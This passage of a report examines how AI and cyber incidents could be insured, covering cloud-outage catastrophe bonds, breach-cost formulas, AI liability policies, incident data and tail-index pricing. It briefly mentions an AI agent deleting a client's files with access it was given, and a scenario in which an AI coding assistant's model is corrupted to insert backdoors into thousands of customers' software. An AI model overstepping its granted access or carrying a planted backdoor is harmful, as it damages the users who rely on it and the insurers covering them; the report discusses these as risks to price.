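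The protection against moral hazard also depends on whose systems the policy covers. A retailer cannot make Amazon's data centre fail. But Parametrix's policy also covers interruptions in the client's own systems, including those caused by ransomware, and the client's precautions affect how long those interruptions last. Similarly, if an AI developer insured incidents with its own model, its precautions would affect those incidents.

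### Catastrophe bonds for cloud outages

A long cloud outage would produce claims on thousands of policies at once. Hannover Re, a large German reinsurer, protects itself against part of this risk with a series of catastrophe bonds called Cumulus Re. The bonds provide retrocession, which is reinsurance for reinsurers. They pay Hannover Re, so the money reaches companies hit by the outage only through their ordinary policies.

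The first two bonds required specified cloud services in certain US regions to be down for more than 24 hours, according to Artemis. In the 2025 bond, each covered service also had its own severity threshold, so a long outage was not enough by itself. The third bond, issued in March 2026, covers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud in major US and EU regions. These regions fall into three tiers by potential exposure, each with a different payout formula, according to Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* (2026). The waiting period has also changed, but its new length isn't public.

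The Cumulus Re cloud outage bond has grown from $13.75 million in 2024 to $20 million in 2025 and $35 million in 2026. Investors paid 93% of the face value for the latest bond, according to Artemis' *Hannover Re renews Cumulus Re parametric cloud outage cat bond at $35m* (2026). They receive no interest but get the full face value at maturity if no covered outage occurs, a return of about 7.5% over roughly a year, part of which they could have earned on safe assets. Investors must have expected to lose less than 7% of the face value on average, because otherwise they would have been better off holding cash.

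The Amazon outage fell well short of the 24-hour condition. Parametrix said recovery work had greatly reduced the impact for more than half of the region's users after the first 2.5 hours. Microsoft and Google also each had a significant outage in the second half of 2025, and the bond did not pay for those either. Investors have therefore not yet lost money on cloud outages, and nobody knows how the trigger would perform in a real catastrophe.

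### Other cyber bonds and the CrowdStrike failure

Parametric triggers are as unusual in cyber bonds as in the wider market. Artemis had listed 14 cyber catastrophe bonds by March 2026, and only the three Cumulus Re deals were parametric. Most of the publicly offered bonds have an indemnity trigger. Artemis reports that one exception, Matterhorn Re, covers the part of an industry-wide cyber loss between $9 billion and $11.5 billion.

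The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, found that investors wanted cyber risks that were extreme but rare. Most recent cyber bonds therefore pay per occurrence, meaning the losses from a single event must exceed the attachment point before the bond pays. If a bond covers an insurer's losses above $500 million from any single event, the insurer could suffer ten separate $100 million attacks, lose $1 billion in total, and receive nothing.

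The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows how high these attachment points are. A faulty update from the security company crashed Windows computers around the world, and some companies took days to recover. According to reports listed by the Casualty Actuarial Society, Parametrix estimated the insured loss at $540 million to $1.08 billion, and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter expected it to stay below $1 billion. Guy Carpenter called the event a "kitty cat", the industry's name for a small catastrophe. Even the top estimate was less than an eighth of the $9 billion at which Matterhorn Re would start to pay.

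Cumulus Re did not pay either. Insurance Journal's *Hannover Re Renews Cloud Outage Catastrophe Bond, Structured by Parametrix* (2025) confirms that Hannover Re did not draw on the first bond in its first year, which included the CrowdStrike failure. The bond's index measures cloud providers' services, but the computers that crashed belonged mostly to CrowdStrike's customers. The bond worked as written, but a buyer who expected it to cover large IT failures in general would have been disappointed.

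This basis risk differs from Jamaica's with Hurricane Beryl, which was the kind of event Jamaica's index measured but didn't reach the level needed for a payout. The cloud index didn't measure the kind of failure CrowdStrike had, so it wouldn't have moved even if the failure had lasted a month. An AI policy could easily fail to pay for a loss for the same reason, because frontier AI could cause damage in more ways than one index is likely to capture.

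As of September, the Cumulus Re renewal was the only cyber bond of 2026, according to Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026). Brittany Baker of CyberCube told Artemis that investors wanted more bonds than sponsors were offering, because sponsors could buy ordinary reinsurance cheaply. She also expects AI to create new risks that standard cyber policies were not meant to cover, which might eventually need their own bonds.

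### Can these bonds withstand AI-driven hacking?

In April 2026, insurers began to worry about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities very quickly. The head of the insurer Arch warned that the model could make cyber losses faster, larger and more systemic, as reported in Intelligent Insurer's *Anthropic’s Mythos a ‘real, current threat’ to the cyber market* (2026). But in July, the investment manager Man Group argued that per-occurrence terms and high attachment points should protect existing cyber bonds when such models become widely available, according to Willard (2026), in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*.

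Man Group has a stake in this question. Artemis' *Man AHL launches awaited UCITS strategy, the Man Systematic Cat Bonds fund* reports that the firm runs a catastrophe bond fund, and the firm has described cyber risk as a promising addition to the market. The argument could still be right. If AI mainly helps criminals carry out many more small and medium-sized attacks, each attack will stay below the attachment point and investors will keep their money.

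The argument is weaker if AI makes attacks of every size more common. If they all became five times as frequent, a bond with a 1% chance of paying in a given year would have almost a 5% chance, whatever its attachment point. The terms also offer little protection if criminals use a single AI-discovered flaw against thousands of companies at once, because an insurer would probably treat the campaign as one occurrence.

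Cyber modellers think catastrophes may become more frequent. The Casualty Actuarial Society suggests that actuaries reconsider the frequencies in their catastrophe models, especially where many companies depend on one supplier. CyberCube has a "High" frequency setting for periods when attacks are easier to carry out or attackers are less inhibited, and thinks both conditions may now hold with Mythos. It adds that AI can also help defenders, so the net effect on losses is uncertain.

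Man Group was also assessing the bonds as an investor. The terms that protect investors from a wave of medium-sized attacks leave those losses with the insurers that sponsored the bonds. A bond that doesn't pay out to insurers despite AI-driven hacking is a good investment, but the lack of a payout is evidence about the price of the risk, not about how well anyone is insured.

### An index for data breaches

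Cloud cover shows that an insurer can measure a digital event quickly. Data breaches show what can go wrong in the next step, when the insurer has to convert the measurement into dollars. The natural index is the number of records stolen. *Parametric insurance for extreme risks* describes a formula that Jacobs published in 2014, using data from the Ponemon Institute, which studies the cost of breaches:

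log(cost) = 7.68 + 0.76 × log(records)

The logarithms are natural and the cost is in dollars. The coefficient of 0.76 means that doubling the number of records raises the predicted cost by 69%. Larger breaches therefore cost less per record, which makes sense because a company needs only one investigation and one set of lawyers per breach.

The formula overestimated the costs of two very large breaches that Ponemon reported in 2018. For 1 million records, it predicts a cost of $79 million, about twice the reported $39 million. For 50 million records, it predicts $1.5 billion, more than four times the reported $350 million. Farkas and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed a rough recalibration that replaces 7.68 with 9.59 and 0.76 with 0.57.

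| Records stolen | Original formula | Recalibrated formula | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.4 million | $0.7 million | – |
| 100,000 | $14 million | $10 million | – |
| 1 million | $79 million | $38 million | $39 million |
| 50 million | $1.5 billion | $358 million | $350 million |
| 500 million | $8.8 billion | $1.3 billion | – |

The recalibrated formula fits both breaches almost perfectly, but a formula with two coefficients can always match two breaches. The fit is therefore not evidence that the formula would predict the cost of a third. Another drawback is that the new formula predicts higher costs than the old one for breaches of fewer than about 23,000 records.

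The two formulas agree fairly well on the breaches that companies experience most often. For larger breaches, the ratio between their predictions grows by a factor of about 1.5 with every tenfold increase in records, and at 500 million records the original formula's prediction is almost seven times the other's. An insurer that tested the original formula on breaches of 10,000 to 100,000 records would have had little reason to doubt it, and would have discovered the mistake on its largest claim, after promising to pay without checking the loss.

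The coefficient also determines whether the insurer can price the cover at all. The number of records stolen is itself heavy-tailed. Maillart and Sornette (2010) found that the probability of a breach larger than a given size is roughly proportional to that size to the power of −0.7. The tail index of the payment is then the coefficient divided by 0.7, which is 1.09 for the original formula and 0.81 for the recalibrated one. The expected payout is therefore infinite under the original formula but finite under the recalibrated one, because of two breaches.

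Even the exponent of 0.7 has a margin of error of about 0.1. Within that margin, the original formula gives a tail index anywhere from 0.95 to 1.27, so the insurer could not be sure whether its expected payout was finite. A maximum payment would solve the pricing problem, as it does for other contracts, but it would not make the formula more accurate for claims below the maximum.

Data breaches are in some respects a favourable case for an index. The index is obviously connected to the damage, companies have suffered thousands of breaches, and Ponemon has studied their costs for years. Designers of an index for AI incidents would start with far less evidence and would have to extrapolate further to estimate the losses that a hybrid contract is meant to cover.

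### Insurance for AI performance

Munich Re's aiSure is the closest existing AI product to parametric insurance. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells it to companies that provide AI systems and companies that use them. A provider can use the cover to back a performance guarantee to its customers. Jia and colleagues report that experts examine the system first and that the price depends on its error rate. They describe a "parametric-like trigger" under which a company using AI can be paid for a financial loss without anyone bringing a legal claim.

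Suppose a company sells an AI system that processes invoices, and guarantees that it will get no more than 1% of them wrong. A customer processes a million invoices and finds errors in 1.5% of them. If the guarantee promises $40 for each error above the limit, the seller owes $200,000 for the extra 5,000 errors, and the insurer reimburses the seller.

This works well because the insurer can observe the system doing the same job many times. With a million invoices and independent errors, chance would rarely move the measured error rate by more than a few hundredths of a percentage point. The total loss is also the sum of many small losses, so it is close to the Gaussian case, where an index performs best. The main danger is a faulty update that causes the same mistake on every invoice, because the errors would then not be independent.

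The price also assumes that the system stays roughly as it was when the experts examined it. In the report by Jia and colleagues, Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine points out that models keep changing, which makes it hard to choose when to assess them. He adds that a general-purpose language model can respond to so many kinds of requests that nobody can anticipate all the possible incidents, even if the customer uses it for one specialised task.

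Liability for harm to third parties is a different risk from poor performance. The invoice system's error rate measures how well it does the work the customer bought it for. A frontier model could meet every accuracy target in its contracts while a criminal used it to shut down a hospital. The hospital may have no contract with the developer, and therefore no guarantee that sets its compensation. Insurers also lack a long series of similar events from which to calculate a rate.

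### Index cover for AI infrastructure

Cloud-outage cover could extend to AI services fairly easily. Parametrix already lists AI among the types of downtime it insures, and an outside firm can test whether a model responds to requests just as it tests whether a database does. This cover would help a business that relies on a chatbot to serve its customers. But the index would measure only whether the model was available, so the cover would not pay out if the model stayed online and gave dangerous answers.

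In November 2026, Arbol, best known for parametric weather insurance, launched cover for the residual value of GPUs, the processors that developers use to train and run AI models (Willard, 2026, *Arbol launches parametric insurance for GPU residual value risk*). Residual value is what the equipment is still worth at a later date, such as when a loan or lease ends. If better chips come out and prices for the old ones collapse, a lender that accepted them as security could lose money.

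Market prices are a natural index for this risk because they directly affect what the lender can recover. But they don't measure whether an AI system has hurt anyone. A serious incident could lower chip prices by reducing demand for AI, or leave them unchanged. Arbol's product protects investors in AI hardware and shouldn't be counted as insurance against AI accidents.

### AI liability policies

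The policies that cover harm to others pay indemnity. Armilla, which sells insurance backed by the Lloyd's of London syndicates Chaucer and Axis Capital, covers legal costs and damages when an AI model makes errors or otherwise underperforms. PICC, a large Chinese insurer, is testing a policy for companies whose generative AI infringes someone's copyright, portrait rights or reputation. According to Jia and colleagues, PICC's policy requires a formal claim before an authority, court or arbitration body. Payment therefore depends on the slow process that parametric cover is meant to avoid.

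Other companies are entering the market, including the start-up Testudo. George Lewin-Smith, who runs it, told S&P Global that he wanted to be early because AI would affect every line of insurance. In a survey of 600 people who help choose their companies' insurance, Jia and colleagues found that more than 90% saw a need for AI cover and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. The answers are hypothetical, though, and an extra 10% on an existing premium would not buy much catastrophe cover.

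Companies that had experienced serious AI failures were among the most interested in cover. This suggests adverse selection, in which the customers most likely to claim are the most eager to buy. An insurer can respond by examining each applicant closely, as Munich Re does, or by offering low limits. Jia and colleagues expect limits to be low at first, as they were in the early years of cyber insurance.

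### Exclusions and unclear wording

A company without a dedicated AI policy has to rely on its ordinary insurance. Jia and colleagues include an analysis of eight common types of policy, adapted from the insurance broker Aon. The table shows some of the losses that a frontier AI incident could cause.

| AI-related loss | Cover available | Limited cover |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' losses from a faulty product or service | Professional liability for technology companies | Product liability |
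| Privacy and security breaches | Cyber | Professional liability for technology companies |
| Interruption of the policyholder's own business | Cyber | None |
| Bodily injury | None | Product liability, general liability, cyber |
| Damage to physical property | None | Product liability, general liability, cyber |
| Market manipulation | None | None |

Cover is weakest for injury and physical damage, which would account for much of the harm in the worst incidents. All eight types of policy exclude market manipulation and autonomous weapons unless the buyer arranges special cover. Even where the analysis lists cover as available, a policy's limit could be far below the loss.

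Insurers are also narrowing existing cover. S&P Global reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked US regulators for permission to limit their liability for claims involving AI systems such as chatbots. They may exclude less in practice than these filings would allow. Garlick (2026), in *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage*, found that cyber insurers likewise first responded to Mythos by revising wordings and exclusions rather than prices.

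Many policies don't mention AI at all, which leaves insurers and buyers unsure what is covered. Chubb, another large insurer, warns that a single AI incident may fall under several policies at once, including cyber, crime, professional liability and general liability. It advises buyers to check what counts as a "security failure" when AI is only part of the cause. Rooprai and Saini (2026) observe in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that insurers had spent years defining what counts as a hack before AI agents raised new questions about it. For example, if an agent deletes a client's files using access the client gave it, there may have been no intruder.

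An index payment could avoid some of these arguments, because the insurer would only have to check the index reading. But a hybrid contract pays smaller losses as indemnity, so that part would still need clear definitions. None of the index products described here covers the liability of a frontier AI developer, and the industry has no accepted trigger for that liability. AIG, for example, has added an index policy for cloud outages while seeking permission to restrict its liability for AI.

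## What AI incident and claims data show about loss sizes

An insurer covering a frontier developer's liability would need to know how large the losses can get. Lopez and Nkameni's hybrid contract assumes that losses are Pareto-type and that an insurer can estimate the tail index γ from past claims. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of γ for AI losses. Databases now list thousands of AI incidents, but researchers built them to track harm rather than to price it.

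### Incident databases

The best-known public collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the database and 9,218 in the monitor, which also lists 5,312 hazards. Both incident counts are larger than the sample of 1,133 floods that Lopez and Thomas used.

Every flood came with a damage estimate, but not every AI incident does. Most AI entries come from news articles, and the AI Incident Database accepts an event if someone alleges harm or near harm. The number of entries can also differ from the number of separate accidents, because a long-running story may appear as one incident or several. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which studied 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that a single product can generate many entries. It also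 notes that news reports favour sudden, alarming events over harm that builds up slowly.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes MIT researchers' severity ratings for about 1,500 AI incidents. Each incident has 30 ratings, covering the direct, indirect and inferred effects of ten kinds of harm, including physical and financial harm, for a total of 44,940. The ratings are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

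An insurer cannot get the tail index γ from such a scale, because γ depends on the ratios between losses. If each step up the scale is half as common as the one below, the same ratings are consistent with a γ of 1 if each step doubles the loss and 3.3 if each step multiplies it by ten.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the records that include a verified dollar loss. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) shows how hard it would be to add losses to the records from company accounts. It matched 1,901 incidents to the risks that US-listed companies had disclosed in their filings, but the filings did not include the incidents' costs. If a company had not disclosed the relevant risk, it was unclear whether the incident had cost it nothing or the company had not reported the cost. The sample also excludes private companies, although OpenAI alone is linked to more incidents than any listed company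 except Alphabet.

### Lawsuits, settlements and claims

Courts and settlements attach dollar amounts to harm, but mostly not to the harm from a disabled hospital or power grid. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) describes an examination of generative AI lawsuits and incidents by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND. Of the 249 lawsuits, 150 concerned intellectual property or the way developers had trained their models. Of the 713 incidents, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes. An insurer can learn little from either group about the cost of a hospital or grid failure.

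The largest amounts can therefore mislead. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about its use of pirated books in training, and is reportedly paying part of that from its own funds, according to EconoFact. But this loss came from a decision about training data, so a policy that covers accidents might well exclude it.

US generative AI lawsuits rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, as reported in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). The increase is that large partly because few people used generative AI in 2021. Trout and colleagues note that the public record is incomplete because many cases settle out of court. They expect some wrongful-death suits against AI companies to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

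AI losses are hard to find in insurers' own records. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses named AI as their second-biggest risk in Allianz's annual ranking, yet it does not make the top 20 in claims data. Allianz says insurers file AI losses under cyber, product liability or directors' liability, and most insurers are not set up to track AI as a cause. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's AI claims centre, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg."

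He may be right about the number of claims. Employees often use AI tools without telling anyone, so an adjuster can easily miss that one was involved. But a billion-dollar loss attracts investigation, so one caused by AI would be unlikely to stay recorded under another cause. The missing claims are more likely to be small and medium-sized, which would matter a lot for the price of ordinary cover and much less for the tail.

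Even an insurer with perfect records would have to decide how much of a loss to attribute to AI. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, defines the incremental loss as the loss with AI minus the loss that would have happened without it. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to break into a hospital that it would have attacked anyway. A database might list the whole $50 million loss as an AI incident, even though the model added only $5 million to it.

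### Incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues compared an index of frontier AI incidents with an index of usage. The incident index draws on public databases, companies' safety disclosures and litigation records, and the usage index on message counts, business spending and the volume of text processed. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350% a year. Over the two years, incidents roughly quadrupled while usage rose about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

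This result is encouraging, and it held up in Trout and colleagues' sensitivity tests. But they consider the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions, and they acknowledge that the index combines very different events. Journalists may also lose interest in minor AI failures as they become familiar, which would lower the ratio without any improvement in safety.

An insurer that charged each client a flat premium would still have seen its claims rise, because claims depend on the number of incidents, not the rate per unit of usage. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest tying premiums to usage.

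The index counts incidents but doesn't measure the size of their losses, where the signs are worse. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In a 2025 lawsuit, a solar company claimed that false statements by Google's AI search had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues describe the contrast between these cases as a sign of thickening tails.

The tail of AI losses may be getting heavier, but the largest loss on record would grow as incidents accumulate even if the tail stayed the same. With a Pareto-type tail, four times as many incidents make the largest loss about 4^γ times as big, where γ measures how heavy the tail is. If γ = 1, the largest loss is about four times as big. The increase from a refund to a loss in the tens of millions is far greater than that. But Trout and colleagues chose these few cases to illustrate a trend, so the cases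 cannot be used to measure it.

### How to estimate a tail index

With enough verified losses, an insurer could measure the tail directly. The simplest tool is the Hill estimator. The insurer takes its k largest losses and compares each with a threshold u, usually the next-largest loss:

γ = (1/k) × [ln(Y₁/u) + ln(Y₂/u) + … + ln(Y_k/u)]

Suppose the threshold is $10 million and five losses exceed it, at $12 million, $15 million, $20 million, $40 million and $200 million. The estimate is 1.13, so the mean loss would be infinite. The largest loss contributes more than half of the estimate. If the company that suffered it had settled in secret, the other four losses would give an estimate of 0.67 and a finite mean. If the insurer instead counted a $1.5 billion copyright settlement along with all five losses, the estimate would be 1.78.

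The estimate also depends on k, the number of largest losses used. If k is too small, the estimate jumps around, and if k is too large, it starts to describe ordinary losses instead of extreme ones. Analysts therefore draw a Hill plot, which shows the estimate for every possible k, and look for a range where it stays level.

The usual alternative, which Lopez and Thomas used for floods, is to fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses over a threshold, meaning the amount x by which each loss exceeds u:

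P(Y − u > x, given Y > u) ≈ (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ)

where σ sets the scale. The method is more flexible than Hill's but less precise for the same number of losses. The table uses the standard approximations for a true γ of 1.

| Losses above the threshold | 95% range, Hill estimator | 95% range, excesses over a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.56–1.44 | 0.12–1.88 |
| 40 | 0.69–1.31 | 0.38–1.62 |
| 100 | 0.80–1.20 | 0.61–1.39 |
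| 400 | 0.90–1.10 | 0.80–1.20 |

Even with data on a hundred large losses, the insurer would still be unsure whether the mean loss was finite. It would need almost 700 verified losses to get a hundred large ones if the threshold for a large loss were the 85th percentile, as in the tornado study.

These ranges account only for sampling error, and biased reporting can also shift the estimate. For example, a true exponent 1/γ of 1.25 gives a finite mean. But if a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to reach the news, the recorded losses will have an exponent of about 0.95, which implies an infinite mean. Secrecy about large settlements has the opposite effect. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) notes that legal action and financial settlements are more likely to become public than a company's other responses to an incident. That doesn't show how the chance of publicity varies with the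 amount, and nobody knows which bias is stronger.

An insurer's own claims data can also understate large losses, because the insurer often records only what it paid. If its policies have a $2 million limit, it records both a $3 million loss and a $300 million loss as $2 million.

### What the tail index does to the price

Suppose a developer buys cover for incidents that cost at least $10 million, and the insurer pays each loss up to a maximum of $1 billion. If the losses follow a Pareto distribution with exponent a = 1/γ, the average payout per incident, in millions of dollars, is

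10 + 10 × (1 − 100^(1−a)) / (a − 1)

or 10 + 10 × ln(100) when a = 1. The table includes a lower and a higher maximum for comparison.

| Exponent 1/γ | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion | Average payout, $100 million maximum | Average payout, $1 billion maximum | Average payout, $10 billion maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.3% | $28 million | $37 million | $43 million |
| 1.0 | 1% | $33 million | $56 million | $79 million |
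| 0.8 | 2.5% | $39 million | $86 million | $159 million |

If the developer has one such incident every ten years on average and the loading is 40%, the annual premium for the $1 billion contract is $5.2 million, $7.8 million or $12.0 million, depending on the exponent. An insurer that assumed an exponent of 1.25 when the true value was 0.8 would collect $5.2 million a year and pay out an average of $8.6 million a year.

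It would probably not discover the mistake for a long time. With an exponent of 0.8, there is a 78% chance that ten incidents in a row stay below $1 billion.

The contract's maximum limits the error. The highest average in the table is 1.4 times the lowest when the maximum is $100 million, but 3.7 times the lowest when it is $10 billion. Higher layers are even more sensitive to the exponent. An insurer that covered only the part of each loss between $500 million and $1 billion would pay an average of $2.4 million per incident with an exponent of 1.25 and $16.3 million with 0.8, almost seven times as much. A hybrid contract uses its index for such large losses, so the price is least certain for the index-based part, which is supposed to be the new part.

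### Cyber losses as a substitute

No measured AI losses are available, so the nearest substitutes come from cyber risk. They include Maillart and Sornette's exponent of about 0.7 for stolen records, the exponents that the two breach-cost formulas imply, and the cyber-loss estimates that Chen and Wang cite.

Decentralised finance, in which programs on a blockchain hold and lend money, offers another comparison. Attackers exploit software flaws, and many of the stolen amounts are visible on the blockchain. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) found that fewer than 50 attacks accounted for about 80% of the losses it considered, and fitted a power law with an exponent of about 1.33.

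The reported exponent can be read in two ways. If it describes the chance of exceeding a given amount, γ is 0.75 and the mean is finite. Many researchers instead report the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by one. Under that reading, γ is 3 and the mean is infinite. The fit is also doubtful. The paper presents a goodness-of-fit test with p < 0.001 as confirmation of the power law, but such a low p-value is normally evidence against the fitted curve.

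The table applies each exponent to the $1 billion contract from the pricing example.

| Substitute for AI losses | Exponent 1/γ | γ | Average payout per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records stolen, if cost rose in proportion | 0.7 | 1.4 | $109 million |
| Breach costs, original formula | 0.92 | 1.09 | $66 million |
| Breach costs, recalibrated formula | 1.23 | 0.81 | $39 million |
| Cyber losses in studies cited by Chen and Wang | 0.59–0.71 | 1.4–1.7 | $105–147 million |
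| Decentralised finance, exponent read as the tail | 1.33 | 0.75 | $34 million |
| Decentralised finance, exponent read as the density | 0.33 | 3 | $322 million |

Even without the last row, the highest average is more than four times the lowest. There is no strong reason to think any of these exponents applies to injuries, infrastructure failures or loss of control.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) checks its categories of loss from AI agents against 10,037 public cyber incidents, and all but one fit a category. It does not estimate how often AI agents will cause claims, and it uses public dollar figures only to check that its severity estimates have roughly the right scale and order. The cyber record does not seem to support much more than this.

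Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes borrowing a whole distribution from a similar process and adjusting it. Take a warehouse that replaces its conventional picking machines with robots controlled by AI. The analyst starts with the known distribution of the old machines' picking times and assumes that, with a small probability ε, the new system suffers an extreme failure drawn from a generalised Pareto distribution:

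F_AI = (1 − ε) × F_old + ε × F_extreme

In a second version, the analyst starts with the old distribution unchanged and re-estimates it as data on the AI system come in. That works well for a warehouse because it picks thousands of items a day. For extreme failures, ε and the tail index come from expert judgement, so a lookalike distribution states an assumption about the tail explicitly but provides no evidence for it.

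### Why there may be no single tail to estimate

All these methods assume that AI losses have a single tail that stays the same long enough to measure, but the systems that cause the losses are changing quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, or eightfold each year. An insurer can either use only the past year's losses, which are very few, or include older ones from systems that nobody uses any more.

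Slow claim payments make this worse. After four years, Travelers has paid less than half the eventual cost of its general liability claims. If AI liability claims take as long, an insurer will learn the cost of claims caused by today's agents only after twelve more doublings.

There are theoretical reasons to expect a heavy tail anyway. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) analyses systems that jump to a different state when some parameter crosses a threshold, and identifies conditions under which ordinary random variation near the threshold produces heavy-tailed damage. The parameter might be how much an agent may do without approval. Losses recorded well below the threshold would give little warning of the jump. The paper also cautions that knowing how an AI system's parameters vary is not enough to determine the distribution of catastrophic losses.

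Alternatively, AI losses may be a mixture of ordinary claims and rare events of a different kind, as in Perrier's formula. Suppose ordinary claims average $1 million, while a share ε of claims comes from the Pareto distribution in the pricing example, with the $1 billion maximum. If ε is 1% and the exponent is 1.25, the average claim costs $1.4 million. If ε is 5% and the exponent is 0.8, it costs $5.2 million. When ε is 1%, an insurer with a hundred claims has a 37% chance of seeing no extreme event. In that case, a Hill plot of its claims might look stable because it would describe only the ordinary ones.

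Losses that are not extreme individually can also endanger an insurer if they occur together. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year and will almost never pay more than $250 million. Now suppose the companies are divided equally among three model providers, and each provider has a 1% chance of a defect that costs all its customers $10 million each. The expected payout is still $100 million a year, but the insurer would have no claims in about 97 years out of 100 and would owe about $3.3 billion in each of the other three.

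No individual loss in this example exceeds $10 million, so a tail estimate based on single claims would not reveal a problem. The insurer also has a 74% chance of receiving no claims for ten years.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. Insurers already advertise cover for familiar threats such as false outputs and models that become less accurate over time. The paper treats a failure at a model provider as the clearest new problem in insuring AI, because it can hit many insurers and their reinsurers at once.

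RAND lists other ways to reach the same result, including an attack that works on many AI systems at once and what the report calls a legal shock. Hinton explains that in a legal shock, a single ruling makes a widespread practice unlawful and exposes every company that followed it. An insurer that watches only for technical failures would miss a legal shock.

If the insured is the model provider, all these losses fall on one policyholder. A developer whose defect costs 333 customers $10 million each could face $3.3 billion of claims. The size of the developer's extreme losses therefore depends on both how many customers share a fault and how much it costs each of them. An insurer can ask about the number of customers.

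### Scenarios, limits and tests instead of history

Insurers have covered risks with little history before, so missing data need not prevent them from covering AI incidents. Trout and colleagues cite early insurers of nuclear power, who estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years. That estimate later proved roughly right, while a government report of the time had estimated one per 20,000.

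The example shows that careful judgement can succeed, but also that two expert estimates can differ by a factor of 50 with no quick way to tell which is better. It concerns accident frequency, which is usually easier to judge than the cost of the worst accident. A reactor also changes far less over its lifetime than an AI system does in a year.

Scenario analysis starts from a description of what could go wrong and then estimates the loss. CyberCube has defined six families of AI events to help insurers identify which policies would cover them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes combining such qualitative descriptions with quantitative models of frontier AI risk. In the paper's simplest case, the loss follows an exponential distribution, which has a light tail.

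An insurer can use a scenario to decide what to prepare for, but someone still has to choose the loss distribution, and that choice matters as much as the scenario. An exponential loss with an average of $56 million exceeds $1 billion about once in 56 million events. The Pareto loss with an exponent of 1.0 has the same average when losses are capped at $1 billion, but without the cap it exceeds $1 billion once in a hundred events. *R-BED* recommends calculating tail measures only where there is a defensible loss distribution, and otherwise reporting stress scenarios and upper and lower bounds.

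Tests can supply some of the missing numbers. Trout and colleagues suggest using performance evaluations as "quasi-actuarial data" for pricing, since an insurer can test the current system instead of waiting for claims about the previous one. If an agent completes 10,000 realistic tasks without a serious error, its error rate is probably below 0.03%. That is useful for an invoice system, but an agent that performs a million such tasks a day could still make up to 300 serious errors daily. The test also does not show how much the worst of them would cost, and it cannot easily reproduce an attacker who keeps looking for a task on which the agent fails.

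Gen Re, a reinsurer, argued in August 2026 that insurers should stop trying to price the most extreme losses. It compared an urn known to hold one amber marble among 20 with an urn of 20 marbles in which the number of amber ones is unknown. Following the economist Frank Knight, Gen Re calls the first case risk and the second uncertainty, and it classes the failure of a widely used AI model as uncertainty. A pricing model will still produce a figure for such an event, but the figure comes from an assumed distribution.

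Gen Re instead suggests limiting the loss in the contract. In its example, an insurer has 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $2 million limit and a $15,000 premium. It collects $150 million in premiums and pays $50 million a year in ordinary claims. Someone then corrupts the model behind an AI coding assistant that 4,000 of the policyholders use, so that it inserts a backdoor into their software. If an attacker used every backdoor at once, the insurer could owe $8 billion. A sub-limit of $100,000 per policy for losses from a shared software source would cap this at $400 million, regardless of the attack's probability.

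An insurer that limits its losses still needs to estimate the probability of an attack, but a rough estimate is good enough. This insurer has $100 million left after paying ordinary claims, before expenses. It loses money on average if the annual chance of the attack is above 1.25% without the sub-limit, or above 25% with it. An insurer with no data could reasonably believe that the chance is below 25%, but would find it much harder to defend a claim that it is below 1.25%.

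The sub-limit keeps the insurer's risk manageable by leaving policyholders to bear most of an extreme loss. A company that lost $2 million to the backdoor would recover $100,000, or 5%.

The calculation also requires counting the policyholders that depend on each provider, and Gen Re accepts that the $400 million bound is only as complete as the insurer's map of those providers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers cannot see which models their clients run or what they use them for. An insurer without a map can still calculate a bound by multiplying the sub-limit by all 10,000 policies, which gives $1 billion, or almost seven years of premiums.

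A contract with a single developer is easier to limit, because it sets a maximum payment. It is harder to price, because there are only a few frontier developers and an error on one contract will not average out over thousands of others. If the maximum is $1 billion and the annual chance of paying it is between one in 1,000 and one in 50, the expected payout is between $1 million and $20 million a year. The two sides could still agree on a premium within that range, but they would have no loss data to calibrate the index payment φ(W) and would have to use judgement to set the amount for each scenario in the contract.

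## Which index could trigger payment for an AI incident, and who could manipulate it

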